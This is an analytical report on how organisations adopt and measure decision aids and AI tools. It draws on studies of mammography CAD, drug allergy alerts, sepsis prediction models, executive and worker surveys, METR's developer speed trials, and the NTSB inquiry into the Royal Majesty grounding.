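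A worker can meet a quota for AI use and still satisfy a supervisor who distrusts AI, because the quota counts queries and the supervisor reads reports. Suppose Marta's insurer requires 200 queries a month and her supervisor distrusts reports written with AI. Marta can send 200 idle queries on the last afternoon of the month and write every report by hand. Head office would think she was a keen user, and her supervisor would still consider her a careful writer. This is decoupling again, carried out by one worker instead of a whole organisation. Her colleague Ines gets real help with her reports from a free chatbot but tells nobody, and her use isn't counted. The insurer would wrongly conclude from its figures that Marta was its best user of AI and that Ines needed encouragement to use it.

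None of these studies followed an employer that did both, so how often this happens is unknown. The e-commerce company Shopify comes close. Its chief executive, Toby Lütke, told staff that embracing AI was "a baseline expectation", and in September 2026 complained that some of them were producing "slop grenades", meaning AI-written emails and code that colleagues have to spend time reviewing. The two messages are consistent, because Lütke was objecting to bad work rather than to AI, but an employee who has heard both may find it hard to tell which uses of AI her supervisor will welcome.

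Employers could reduce the conflict by having the person who judges the work also judge whether AI helped with it. The results of Meyers and colleagues suggest that open encouragement would make supervisors less suspicious, and a quota is a strong form of encouragement. However, a quota also gives supervisors a new reason for doubt if they know that workers make many of the queries just to meet it.

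## Records of aids that hospitals bought and clinicians overrode

Hospitals can learn much more about how staff use a tool than an employer that sets a quota, which learns little more than how often people open it. When a drug warning interrupts a doctor, the computer logs the warning, the doctor's response and whether the patient then received the drug. Cancer registries later show which women had a tumour that their radiologist did not report. In some of these records, clinicians rejected more than 95% of an aid's output. Many of the rejections were correct, so a high rejection rate is not necessarily evidence of disuse.

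### Computer-aided detection in mammography

Computer-aided detection (CAD) is software that marks suspicious areas on a medical image. In breast screening, a radiologist reads the mammogram (breast X-ray), then checks the software's marks before deciding whether to call the woman back for more tests. The US Food and Drug Administration approved CAD for mammograms in 1998, but in 2001 radiologists still used it for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. In 2002 Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65, increased its payment for CAD. By 2008, radiologists used it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

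*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports these Medicare figures and a second series from a group of US registries. In the registries, digital mammograms read with CAD rose from 5% of all screening mammograms in 2003 to 83% in 2012. Part of that rise came from the switch from film to digital images, so the Medicare figures are a better guide to how fast CAD itself spread.

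Medicare paid roughly $7 extra per examination for CAD, and many private insurers paid more than $20. Mun, Wong and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service*, credit the payment with the rapid uptake and say the payment was a response to a shortage of radiologists willing to read mammograms at low rates. The timing supports their account, but the payment was probably not the only cause, because digital images also made CAD more convenient by removing the need to scan film first.

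Many radiologists had more faith in a second reading by a colleague than in the computer-aided detection (CAD) that their practices had bought. Masud, Al-Rei and Lokker (2019), in *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*, reviewed nine studies of how clinics adopted CAD, including a survey of 257 radiologists. In the survey, 74% said that a colleague's second reading improved cancer detection, and 55% said the same of CAD. Yet more than three quarters used CAD for at least some screening mammograms, while 72% had no second reading by a colleague. Insurers paid extra for CAD but not for a second radiologist, whose time was also scarce.

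In Britain, two people normally read each screening mammogram. A British study found that replacing the second reader with CAD would add between £227 and £590 to the cost of screening 1,000 women, because the equipment, training and extra tests would cost more than the reading time saved. CAD was therefore a poor purchase without a special fee for using it, even where it would have saved a radiologist's time.

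Radiologists at practices that had CAD dismissed nearly all of its marks. In a study of 12,860 patients at a community breast centre, they rejected 97.4%, according to Nover, Jagtap and colleagues (2009) in *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*. They had little choice, because most of the marks are false. On Lehman and colleagues' figures, CAD puts 2,000 to 4,000 false marks on the mammograms of every 1,000 women, of whom perhaps six have a detectable cancer. If the software makes 3,000 marks and radiologists reject 97.4%, they still accept 78, and most of those must be false too.

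The study with the 97.4% rejection rate was favourable to CAD. The radiologists found 41 of 49 cancers on their own and the other eight after looking at the marks, a gain of almost 20%. The share of women they called back rose from 6.5% to 7.7%, or about 19 extra recalls for each extra cancer. Many women would accept that trade-off, so an aid can be worth having even if its operators reject nearly everything it marks.

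### What CAD did in ordinary practice

Lehman and colleagues tested whether this benefit appeared in everyday work. They collected 625,625 digital screening examinations from 66 US facilities between 2003 and 2009. The 271 radiologists in the study had read 495,818 of them with CAD and 129,807 without. The researchers used tumour registries to identify which women were diagnosed with breast cancer within a year of the examination.

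| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers that radiologists flagged | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Share of women without cancer whom they cleared | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Invasive cancers found per 1,000 examinations | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Ductal carcinomas in situ found per 1,000 examinations | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Share of cancers flagged by the 107 radiologists who worked both ways | 83.3% | 89.6% |

The differences in the first three rows are small enough to be due to chance. Radiologists using CAD did find more ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer that is confined to the milk ducts and does not always become dangerous. Excluding each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change the results, so inexperience does not explain the lack of benefit.

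The last row is more worrying, because it compares the same radiologists with and without CAD, and the difference is statistically significant. But they read only 45,990 examinations without CAD, which would have included a couple of hundred cancers at most, and they may have used CAD more often on difficult images. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this result. The study is good evidence that CAD did not help much, but weaker evidence that it did harm.

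The earlier study's design may help explain why it found eight extra cancers out of 49 when the later one found none. Its radiologists recorded a verdict and then looked again with the marks. A second look will turn up a few missed things even without marks, and people who know it is coming may take less care over the first. Radiologists are also more likely to overlook a visible tumour if CAD fails to mark it, according to a large study that Lehman and colleagues cite. This is the omission error from the flight-simulator experiments, and it could cancel out what the marks add. Radiologists can also misjudge what a mark means. Branch, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, found that radiologists overestimate the chance of cancer when they know only the software's verdict and its error rates.

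Lehman and colleagues put the cost of CAD at more than $400 million a year in the United States. In one small study reviewed by Masud, Al-Rei and Lokker, checking CAD's marks lengthened each reading by 23 seconds. If that held for the roughly 26 million American screening mammograms read with CAD each year, radiologists spent about 165,000 hours a year on this, mostly rejecting marks.

In 2017, new billing codes ended the separate fee for CAD by including it in the price of a mammogram. This change could have been a good test of why practices used CAD, but the telephone surveys that Masud, Al-Rei and Lokker cite stop in 2016. In that year, 92% of digital mammography practices had CAD, about the same share as in 2008. The surveys show that practices did not abandon CAD in the year after Lehman and colleagues published their results, when practices could still charge separately for it. Even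 without the fee, a practice that already owned the software would have had little reason to remove it.

### Newer AI for the same X-rays

CAD's record gave little reason to expect later attempts to do better. In 2021, Mun and colleagues cited a contest in which 126 teams built AI to read mammograms and failed to beat radiologists. They thought it highly unlikely that insurers would ever pay extra for AI in radiology again.

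A Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women has since given a very different result. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*, Gommers and colleagues (2026) report that radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% for the usual two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Women in the AI group had 12% fewer cancers diagnosed between screenings, though this difference could be due to chance. Interim results had shown that using AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

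These percentages are lower than the American ones partly because Swedish women wait longer between screenings, so missed or new cancers have more time to come to light. The comparison within the trial matters more than the one between countries, and it is stronger evidence than Lehman and colleagues had. The trial randomly selected which women's mammograms got the AI, so radiologists could not save it for the difficult ones. It also compared the AI with two radiologists instead of one.

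The two technologies also fit into the work differently. CAD added marks to every examination, and the radiologist had to dismiss them. The Swedish AI also marked suspicious areas, but it first scored each examination for risk, so that one radiologist read most of them and two read the riskiest. Radiologists have less to read with such a system, so they benefit even on days when it finds no cancer. A hospital would be wrong to reject the new AI because CAD failed, though scepticism about CAD would have saved it money in 2015.

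### Drug allergy alerts

The US government also paid for the spread of electronic health records, on a far larger scale. Under a 2009 law, hospitals and doctors could claim federal money if they adopted these records and showed "meaningful use" of them by meeting a list of targets. One early target was to have automatic checks for drug interactions and allergies switched on. A hospital could meet this target even if its doctors ignored the warnings.

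The Meaningful Use programme paid out tens of billions of dollars to encourage the adoption of electronic health records. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026) argue in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* that hospitals adopted these systems before anyone had fixed their main faults. One result was alert fatigue, in which clinicians see so many irrelevant warnings that they stop paying attention to any of them.

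Masud, Cimino and Colicchio examined all 101,492 drug allergy alerts that the University of Alabama at Birmingham Hospital showed its prescribers in 2023, about 11 for each patient who had any. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. A recent review that the researchers cite found lower override rates for this kind of alert, from 44% to 97%.

Many of the alerts deserved to be overridden. Only 9.7% were for the exact drug listed in the patient's allergy record, and the rest were for related drugs. A third of the recorded reactions were of kinds the immune system does not cause, such as nausea. In 70% of cases the hospital had already given the patient the drug that set off the alert, usually after recording the allergy. A doctor who withheld the drug after every alert would have denied patients painkillers and antibiotics they had taken before without apparent trouble.

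The override rate alone cannot show how many overrides were right. A better check is whether the rate changes with the strength of the warning, and at Birmingham it hardly did. A prescriber who weighed each alert would surely override fewer when the possible reaction was life-threatening, or when the patient had never had the drug.

| Type of alert | Share overridden |
|---|---|
| Recorded reaction not life-threatening | 98.9% |
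| Recorded reaction potentially life-threatening | 98.5% |
| Hospital had given the patient the drug before | 98.9% |
| No record of the patient receiving the drug | 98.8% |
| Drug identical to the recorded allergen | 98.7% |
| Drug in the same class as the recorded allergen | 99.0% |

This pattern suggests that the doctors overrode alerts out of habit. Most of the overrides were probably right, but the doctors seem to have been right because the alerts were so often wrong, not because they considered each one. Some may have had good reasons that the records do not contain, such as a patient saying that she took the drug at home last year. It seems less likely that such reasons were equally common for every type of alert.

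The system asked prescribers to give a reason for overriding an alert. The most common choice, at 43%, was "Interaction noted, will take precautions". But doctors at the hospital told the researchers informally that they often expect these alerts and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default. So the entry, like Marta's "score reviewed", is mainly evidence that the screen required one.

Masud, Cimino and Colicchio cite research in which inappropriate overrides were associated with a sixfold increase in the risk of harm from a drug. They suggest suppressing alerts about drugs that the patient has already tolerated, which could remove 52 to 70% of the alerts, or more than 50,000 interruptions a year at this one hospital. Someone would first have to confirm that these patients did tolerate the drug, since a record that a nurse gave it does not show how the patient reacted. Doctors who have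 learned to dismiss every alert may also need time to notice that the remaining ones are better.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection that damages the body's organs. Hospitals have reason to want a tool that predicts it, because early treatment saves lives, international guidelines strongly recommend screening patients for it, and US health agencies judge hospitals partly on their sepsis rates. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose electronic records more than half of US hospitals use, released a prediction model that works inside those records, and hundreds of hospitals switched it on. The model gives each patient a risk score every 15 minutes, and a high score can set off an alert.

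Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the scores that Epic's model gave during 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The model missed 1,709 of these cases, or 67%, although it would have raised an alert for 18% of all patients. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, it scored the first higher only 63% of the time. Epic had reported 76 to 83%.

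Much of the gap comes from how each side defined a successful prediction. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated it from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and discarded scores from after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, a member of the team, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had in effect built a model to predict the cases doctors spot, when they spot them. He added that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

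An override log can include accurate alerts that doctors were right to dismiss, for example because they had already ordered antibiotics. Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, cites a later study in which the model's accuracy fell from 87% to 53% when researchers counted only predictions made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The model therefore gave doctors almost no help before they suspected an infection.

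Epic disputed the Michigan findings. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had chosen a low alert threshold, suitable for a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients. It said doctors and nurses on a ward would need a higher threshold, which would give fewer false alarms. Epic also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients with sepsis "who otherwise might have been missed".

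The threshold was within Epic's recommended range. Raising it would have reduced false alarms, but the model already missed 67% of cases and would have missed more. A better argument for the model is that an alert might have helped the 183 patients who had sepsis and did not get antibiotics promptly. But staff would have had to assess 6,971 patients to find them, or 38 for each one. A hospital could reasonably decide that this was worth doing, though a tired nurse doing the assessments might reasonably disagree.

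Results also varied by hospital. In a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. These are presumably the hospitals that most want help finding sepsis.

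### Epic's second version

In 2022 Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model that each hospital can adjust using data on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the new and old versions on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. Depending on the system, the new version scored a patient with sepsis above one without it 82 to 92% of the time, and the old version 65 to 84%. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13 to 26% of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis, about twice the share for the old one.

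This is a real improvement, but a hospital would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that would begin within 12 hours. Epic also advises ignoring the scores of patients in their first hour who have not yet had a blood count. At Michigan, 30% of the patients with sepsis met the criteria in that window, so the model could not have warned anyone about them.

The new version was already sending alerts during this study, which could have made it look more accurate than it was. An alert may lead a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the definition of sepsis that the researchers used. Sepsis rates did not rise after the switch, so the effect was probably small. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided the problem by running the new version at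 the nine hospitals of the Mass General Brigham health system without showing clinicians its scores. By the same definition of sepsis, it ranked patients correctly 89% of the time. That fell to 75% when the researchers counted only the scores from before anyone had ordered a lactic acid test, an early sign that a doctor suspects sepsis.

Dutta and colleagues also tried two other official definitions of sepsis. Of 198,494 encounters, 5,832 counted as sepsis under one definition, 3,881 under another and 2,366 under the third. Whether a doctor was right to dismiss an alert can therefore depend on which definition the hospital uses, even in hindsight.

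In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 organisations were still using the old version of the sepsis tool, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new one. Wong, Currey and colleagues note that health systems commonly install such tools without testing them on their own patients. A hospital that never runs the test will not learn that it should switch. If it mainly wants to show that it screens for sepsis, it can do so with either version.

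### TREWS, a sepsis alert that clinicians answered

Clinicians responded to most alerts from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which was developed at Johns Hopkins University and also reads patients' records to warn of sepsis. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports that over two years at five hospitals, clinicians entered an assessment for 89% of the system's 31,591 alerts, and for 73% within three hours. Clinicians typically respond to between 6% and 45% of alerts from comparable systems. Staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, according to Mirugwe.

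Clinicians could in principle have clicked through many of the 89% just to clear the screen, but their assessments followed the evidence, unlike the allergy overrides in Alabama. They confirmed sepsis in 71% of the assessed alerts for patients who turned out to have it, and in about a quarter of the others. This gap may be somewhat overstated, because a doctor who confirms sepsis will order treatment that makes the case look like sepsis afterwards. Still, people who were clicking only to clear the screen would not have produced it.

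Henry and colleagues interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at one of the hospitals about why they used TREWS. None of them fully understood how it worked, and some misunderstood it, but this did not deter them. They had seen how it performed on patients they knew, or a colleague had recommended it, or they had read how its developers tested it. They could question the developers and ask for changes. It also helped that TREWS replaced an older alert that one doctor called "irritating" because it kept prompting for a blood test even after the doctor had ruled out sepsis.

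The timing of TREWS alerts probably mattered a good deal. At the clinicians' request, the system waited for a sign of organ damage before raising an alert. This gave up some early warning, but doctors could check at the bedside whether the alert made sense. Waiting also made detection easier, which is one reason not to compare TREWS's 82% detection rate directly with the first Epic model's 33%. Clinicians confirmed 38% of the alerts they assessed, so answering one was seldom a complete waste of time. They may have trusted TREWS largely because its alerts were right more often than those they were used to.

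Patients seem to have benefited. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a review, cites a study of more than 590,000 encounters in which in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not. But the study did not randomly assign clinicians to respond quickly. They may have been slower on busy nights or with confusing cases, and those patients might have done worse anyway. TREWS's developers also did much of the research on it, including the interviews. Mirugwe gives most of the credit to clinicians' involvement in the design, but accepts that TREWS and the Epic model differ in too many ways to be sure.

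### What radiologists do with an unexplained answer

The TREWS interviews were about a system that people liked. Radiologists had more trouble with the AI tools that Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) studied in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*. The researchers observed three departments of a large US hospital, where radiologists used AI to help diagnose breast cancer, diagnose lung cancer and estimate the age of children's bones. In all three, the AI often disagreed with the radiologist's first judgment without explaining why. This left radiologists less certain, and they had to decide how to respond while more images were waiting.

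Radiologists in only one of the three departments regularly used the AI's answers. They had worked out ways of questioning those answers by comparing them with what they knew and could see. Radiologists in the other two departments did not do this, and they did not consistently use the AI's answers in their final decisions. A radiologist who re-examines the image and concludes that the AI is wrong has used it well, but the log will record the same override as for one who ignored the answer.

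Dismissed alerts can also be useful in other ways. One doctor told Henry and colleagues that a TREWS alert might "make you think of [an] alternative diagnosis", though doctors insisted that the final judgment was their own. In the small study that timed radiologists viewing CAD marks, the marks changed the conclusion in five of 267 cases, but they made the radiologist more confident in 38 and less confident in 21. A count of overrides would have missed these changes in confidence.

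## Surveys of executives and workers

Researchers can use surveys to ask executives why their hospital bought an alert system and clinicians why they dismiss its alerts. Override logs seldom show the clinicians' reasons and contain nothing about the purchase. Surveys also reach thousands of organisations that would not share their records, and they are the best large-scale source on what adopters expect from a purchase. But respondents can report only what they know or believe, and many do not know how a tool has changed their work.

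### What executives report

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks ran three of the four national surveys, and a university ran the fourth. In the US and Britain, recruiters telephoned the executives to confirm who they were, and nobody paid them to answer. This is a strength because as many as 80% of respondents to paid online surveys of narrow groups, such as executives, may be impostors, according to research the paper cites.

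On average, 69% of firms used some form of AI, ranging from 59% in Australia to 78% in the US. The definition included robots and older kinds of machine learning. The most common use was generating text with a language model, which 41% of firms did. Outside Australia, the researchers gave more weight to firms with more employees, so the American figure means roughly that firms using AI employ 78% of workers. The US Census Bureau, which counts each business equally and asks a different question, found that 18% of businesses used AI in December 2025.

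Employees are less likely than executives to say that their organisation has adopted AI. In August 2026, 49% of US employees told the polling company Gallup that their organisation had integrated AI to improve how it works. Some of the gap must come from the wording, since a firm can use AI by paying for a few chatbot subscriptions without really integrating it. Some employees may also not know what their employer has bought.

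The executives did not use AI much. In a typical working week, about 28% never used it, 41% used it for up to an hour, 24% for one to five hours and 7% for longer. Yotzov and colleagues calculated an average of 1.5 hours by assuming that the heaviest users averaged 7.5 hours. If those users averaged 15 hours, the overall average would be about two hours. US employees averaged 1.8 hours, so the executives who buy AI seem to use it about as much as employees do.

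Of the executives surveyed, 89% reported that AI had had no effect on productivity, defined as sales per employee, over the previous three years, and more than 90% reported no effect on the number of employees. These shares include firms that had no AI. But if 69% of firms used AI and only 11% reported any effect on productivity, at least 58% used it and reported none, which is more than four fifths of the users.

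The same executives predicted that AI would raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years and cut employment by 0.7%. 60% expected no effect on productivity, so a minority accounted for all the predicted gain. 75% of firms expected to be using AI, so at least 35% must have expected to use it without becoming more productive.

The low price of AI may explain why firms buy it. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 734 US financial executives. The median firm with fewer than 500 workers planned to spend $357 per employee on AI in 2026, and the median larger firm $258. For someone earning $60,000 a year, $357 pays for about 12 hours of work, so a tool that saved that much useful time in a year would cover its price, but executives would not notice the difference in the sales figures. A firm may also pay that much just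 to keep up with its competitors.

### Two estimates of the gain

Baslandze and colleagues found larger gains than Yotzov and colleagues did, although they ran their survey at almost the same time. The table compares their results with the answers of the American executives in the four-country survey.

| | Yotzov and colleagues, US executives | Baslandze and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on productivity so far | Under 0.3% over three years | 0.6% in 2025 |
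| Expected effect on productivity | 2.3% over three years | 1.8% in 2026 |
| Expected effect on employment | −1.2% over three years | Just under −0.4% in 2026 |

The results conflict less than their headlines do. "Nine in ten firms report no effect" and "AI raised productivity" can both be true. For example, if ten firms in 100 gain 2.5% and the rest gain nothing, the average gain is 0.25%. The employment forecasts are almost identical when converted to yearly figures.

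Part of the remaining gap comes from how the researchers converted multiple-choice answers into percentages. Yotzov and colleagues offered five answers and counted every gain above 5% as 7.5%. Baslandze and colleagues offered seven and counted every gain above 10% as 15%. An executive's estimate that AI had raised sales by 12% would therefore count as 7.5% in the first survey and 15% in the second.

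The questions also differed. Yotzov and colleagues asked about sales per employee, while Baslandze and colleagues asked separately about revenue and employment, then subtracted the change in employment from the change in revenue. Baslandze and colleagues also added members of business associations and Duke University alumni to their usual panel, who may work at firms that are keener on AI. In an earlier draft, they wrote that the other survey generally corroborated theirs, which seems fair. The two surveys are not fully independent, though, because the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta took part in both and one of its economists worked on both papers.

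In the second survey, Baslandze and colleagues asked executives directly about output per worker. The executives reported gains for 2025 of 1.7% at smaller firms and 2.1% at larger ones, about three times the 0.6% implied by their own answers on revenue and employment. Baslandze and colleagues think revenue lags behind because staff are still learning to use the tools and some quality improvements have not yet appeared in the accounts. They note that the gains executives reported for 2025 closely match the gains implied for 2026.

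However, the 2026 figures are forecasts by the same executives. The match shows that they expect revenue to catch up with their impressions, but they would expect this even if their impressions were wrong. Only later accounts could show whether revenue was delayed or the executives had overestimated.

Baslandze and colleagues also asked why firms invested in AI. Implied productivity rose more at firms that rated improving their products, or reaching and serving customers better, as a very important reason. Firms that wanted to cut labour costs did not report clearly larger gains. Enthusiastic executives may rate both the motives and the results highly, so this pattern does not establish which motive leads to success. The eight motives in the analysis did not include copying a rival or impressing investors, and an executive who had bought AI for either reason might not admit it.

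### Opposite forecasts about jobs

Yotzov and colleagues also asked roughly 3,000 US employees the same questions about jobs and productivity. The employees expected AI to increase the number of jobs at their firms by 0.5% over three years, while US executives expected a fall of 1.2%. Employees also expected a smaller gain in productivity, 0.9% against the executives' 2.3%.

The employees may not see how the cuts would happen. Yotzov and colleagues asked some of the British executives who expected job losses how they would make them, and the answers implied that about two thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people. If Marta's insurer stopped replacing claims handlers who left, her team could shrink for years without any redundancies, and the executives setting the hiring budget would know about the plan long before she did.

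The executives' forecast may still be wrong. Yotzov and colleagues show that executives in their panels predict their firms' sales and employment fairly well a year ahead, but they base those predictions on years of experience with ordinary business, and few had yet seen AI change either number. Employees at smaller firms may also have good reason for optimism, since Baslandze and colleagues found that executives at those firms expected AI to increase employment very slightly in 2026, while those at larger firms expected a 0.7% cut.

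Some workers may also be worried even when the average forecast does not show it. Sanders (2026), reporting for the Associated Press on a Gallup poll from February, describes growing alarm among US workers that new technology will replace their jobs. Many of the workers who did not use AI said that they preferred to work without it, objected to it on ethical grounds or worried about data privacy, and a more accurate tool would not address any of these objections.

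### Who has a say, and what workers want automated

Most American workers want more influence over new technology than they have. Gallup, the non-profit Jobs for the Future and others surveyed more than 18,000 workers in 2025 for the first American Job Quality Study. Of these workers, 12% said they had a lot of influence over which technologies their workplace adopted and 25% said they had some, but 71% thought that they and their co-workers should have at least some. Gallup's *Employees With Influence on Tech Adoption Are More Satisfied* reports that 55% had less influence than they thought they should.

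Among workers with a lot of influence, 58% were highly satisfied with their jobs, compared with 24% of those with none. Senior staff probably have both more influence and better jobs, which would explain some of this difference even if influence had no effect on satisfaction. Hertel-Fernandez and Kochan (2026) controlled for industry, occupation and many other characteristics, and still found that workers who wanted more say than they had were less satisfied and more anxious. Their comparison cannot rule out that unhappy workers notice their lack of influence more.

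Hertel-Fernandez and Kochan also found that workers with union representation reported larger shortfalls in their say over technology than other workers did, partly because they wanted more say. A large shortfall can therefore reflect high expectations as well as a secretive employer.

For the second edition of *The American Job Quality Study* (2026), Gallup surveyed more than 17,000 workers in early 2026, over 11,000 of whom had also taken part the year before. Of the employees who used AI at least weekly, 52% had "quality jobs", a measure that covers pay, safety, prospects, schedules and influence, compared with 32% of those who never used AI. This gap doesn't show that AI improves jobs, because office workers have more use for a chatbot than cleaners do and tend to have better pay and schedules anyway. Following the same people over several years could show whether their jobs change after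 they start using AI.

In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), Shao, Zope and colleagues, mostly at Stanford University, asked workers which tasks they would hand over. The questions above did not cover this. They surveyed 1,500 workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks, and had AI experts judge whether AI could do each one. Workers favoured automating 46% of the tasks, often to free time for more valuable work. When the researchers matched the tasks with products from start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator, 41% of the matches involved tasks that workers had little wish to automate.

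This count of start-ups suggests that developers often aim at work that operators would rather keep, but it does not show how much money went to each task or what employers bought. An employer might gain most from automating a task that its staff enjoy, if they spend a lot of time on it. But it should expect them to be less eager to use that tool than one that does their filing.

Some workers, like Ines with her free chatbot, have already chosen tools that their employers have not approved. Companies that sell software to detect or replace such tools publish surveys suggesting that the practice is widespread. These surveys are weak evidence, because an alarming figure helps the company sell its product, and the company can publish only the results it likes. Online panels can include people who lie about their jobs to collect a fee. A survey may also count someone who once asked a chatbot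 to reword an email the same as someone who pastes customer files into it every day. The true figure could still be higher, since people who hide a tool from their employer may also hide it from a pollster.

### Developers who thought they were faster

To check whether workers can judge what AI does for them, researchers have to measure the work as well as ask about it. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, describes two experiments that did both. In the first, which ran from February to June 2025, sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks on open-source projects they already worked on, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one.

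Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, but the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. The result surprised the researchers, according to Fortune.

The developers may have mistaken ease for speed, since waiting for a program to write code is less tiring than writing it. If so, they could reasonably prefer the tool even though it slowed them down, and an employer who asked whether to renew the subscription would hear only praise. The trial covered a small number of developers who knew their projects well, so newcomers might have saved time with the same tools.

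The 19% figure applies to the AI tools of early 2025 and is out of date. In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The developers worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, the original developers took an estimated 18% less time and the new ones 4% less. Both confidence intervals included a small slowdown. They ranged from 38% less time to 9% more for the original group, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new one.

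METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks the true gain was probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so some refused to take part, and 30 to 50% of those who took part held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the others. The true saving is 25%. If she holds back three of the five tasks on which AI helps, the measured saving is only 14%.

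Paying $50 an hour instead of $150 probably also discouraged people. Other developers worked on something else while their AI agents ran, which made it hard to say how long a task took.

Like a survey answer, developers' refusal to work without AI shows that they valued the tools highly. But the first experiment had already shown that developers could value a tool that slowed them down. The measured times make METR's conclusion that AI had become more helpful by early 2026 more convincing than the refusals alone would, because they moved in the same direction despite the missing tasks. Neither experiment covers the much stronger tools released since then.

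### Speed and value

Even an accurate estimate of how much faster workers have become can exaggerate what their employer gains. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. METR also asked in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers were only 1.4 to 2 times.

The executives whom Baslandze and colleagues surveyed saw more output per worker than their firms' revenue implied. This could happen if AI speeds up work that adds little value. For example, a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of three has tripled her speed on that task, but the value of her work has hardly changed if she would not have built the chart by hand and nobody much needs it.

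METR has reasons to think even the lower figures are too high. Its own staff, who knew about METR's first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents said on at least two questions that AI had made their work ten or more times as valuable. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the change. Respondents also recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first trial was measuring a slowdown among other developers.

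Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample was far from representative. Enthusiasts may have been more willing to answer, although about 70% of respondents were paid.

Anthropic drew on a survey of how its staff used its models in a risk report of February 2026. METR (2026) judged that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size, the way Anthropic framed the questions and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

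### Mistaken beliefs and real motives

The executive surveys are much better evidence about adoption than about productivity, because an executive who expects a 2% gain may buy AI because of that belief, whether or not the gain comes. The surveys also show that many firms use AI without expecting it to make them more productive, which is hard to explain if higher productivity is the only motive.

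To measure a tool's effect, an organisation has to compare work done with and without it. METR suggests taking AI away from some survey respondents for a month, which would at least test their stated enthusiasm. An employer could more easily give a new tool to a random half of its teams at first and compare their finished work with that of the others. It would have to do this early, because once people rely on the tool, many will refuse to join the group without it.

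## Official investigations of accidents and failed public systems

Official investigators can demand contracts and emails, question operators and test equipment, so they can find embarrassing motives that an executive could leave out of a survey answer. Four such inquiries covered a grounded ship, where operators trusted the automation too much; a train collision, where they silenced it; two air crashes, where they did not know about it; and a welfare scheme, where they could not stop it.

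### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 and later ran aground. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the grounding to a loose cable. About 52 minutes into the voyage, the ship's GPS receiver lost its connection to the antenna and switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading. The estimate did not account for wind or current, so the ship began to drift off its planned course by about half a nautical mile an hour.

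The receiver chirped for one second and showed the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a small screen in the chart room, behind the officers' usual position. It also marked its data as invalid, but the makers of the autopilot had not programmed it to read that mark, because they expected a receiver without a signal to send blank data. The autopilot kept steering by the estimated position, and the map on the officers' main display showed the ship on its planned course.

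The crew had two checks on the GPS, but neither was independent of it. An alarm sounded if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own dead reckoning. Both positions now came from the same speed and compass readings, so they agreed and the alarm stayed silent. The officers also plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, as the master required, but they copied the position from the GPS.

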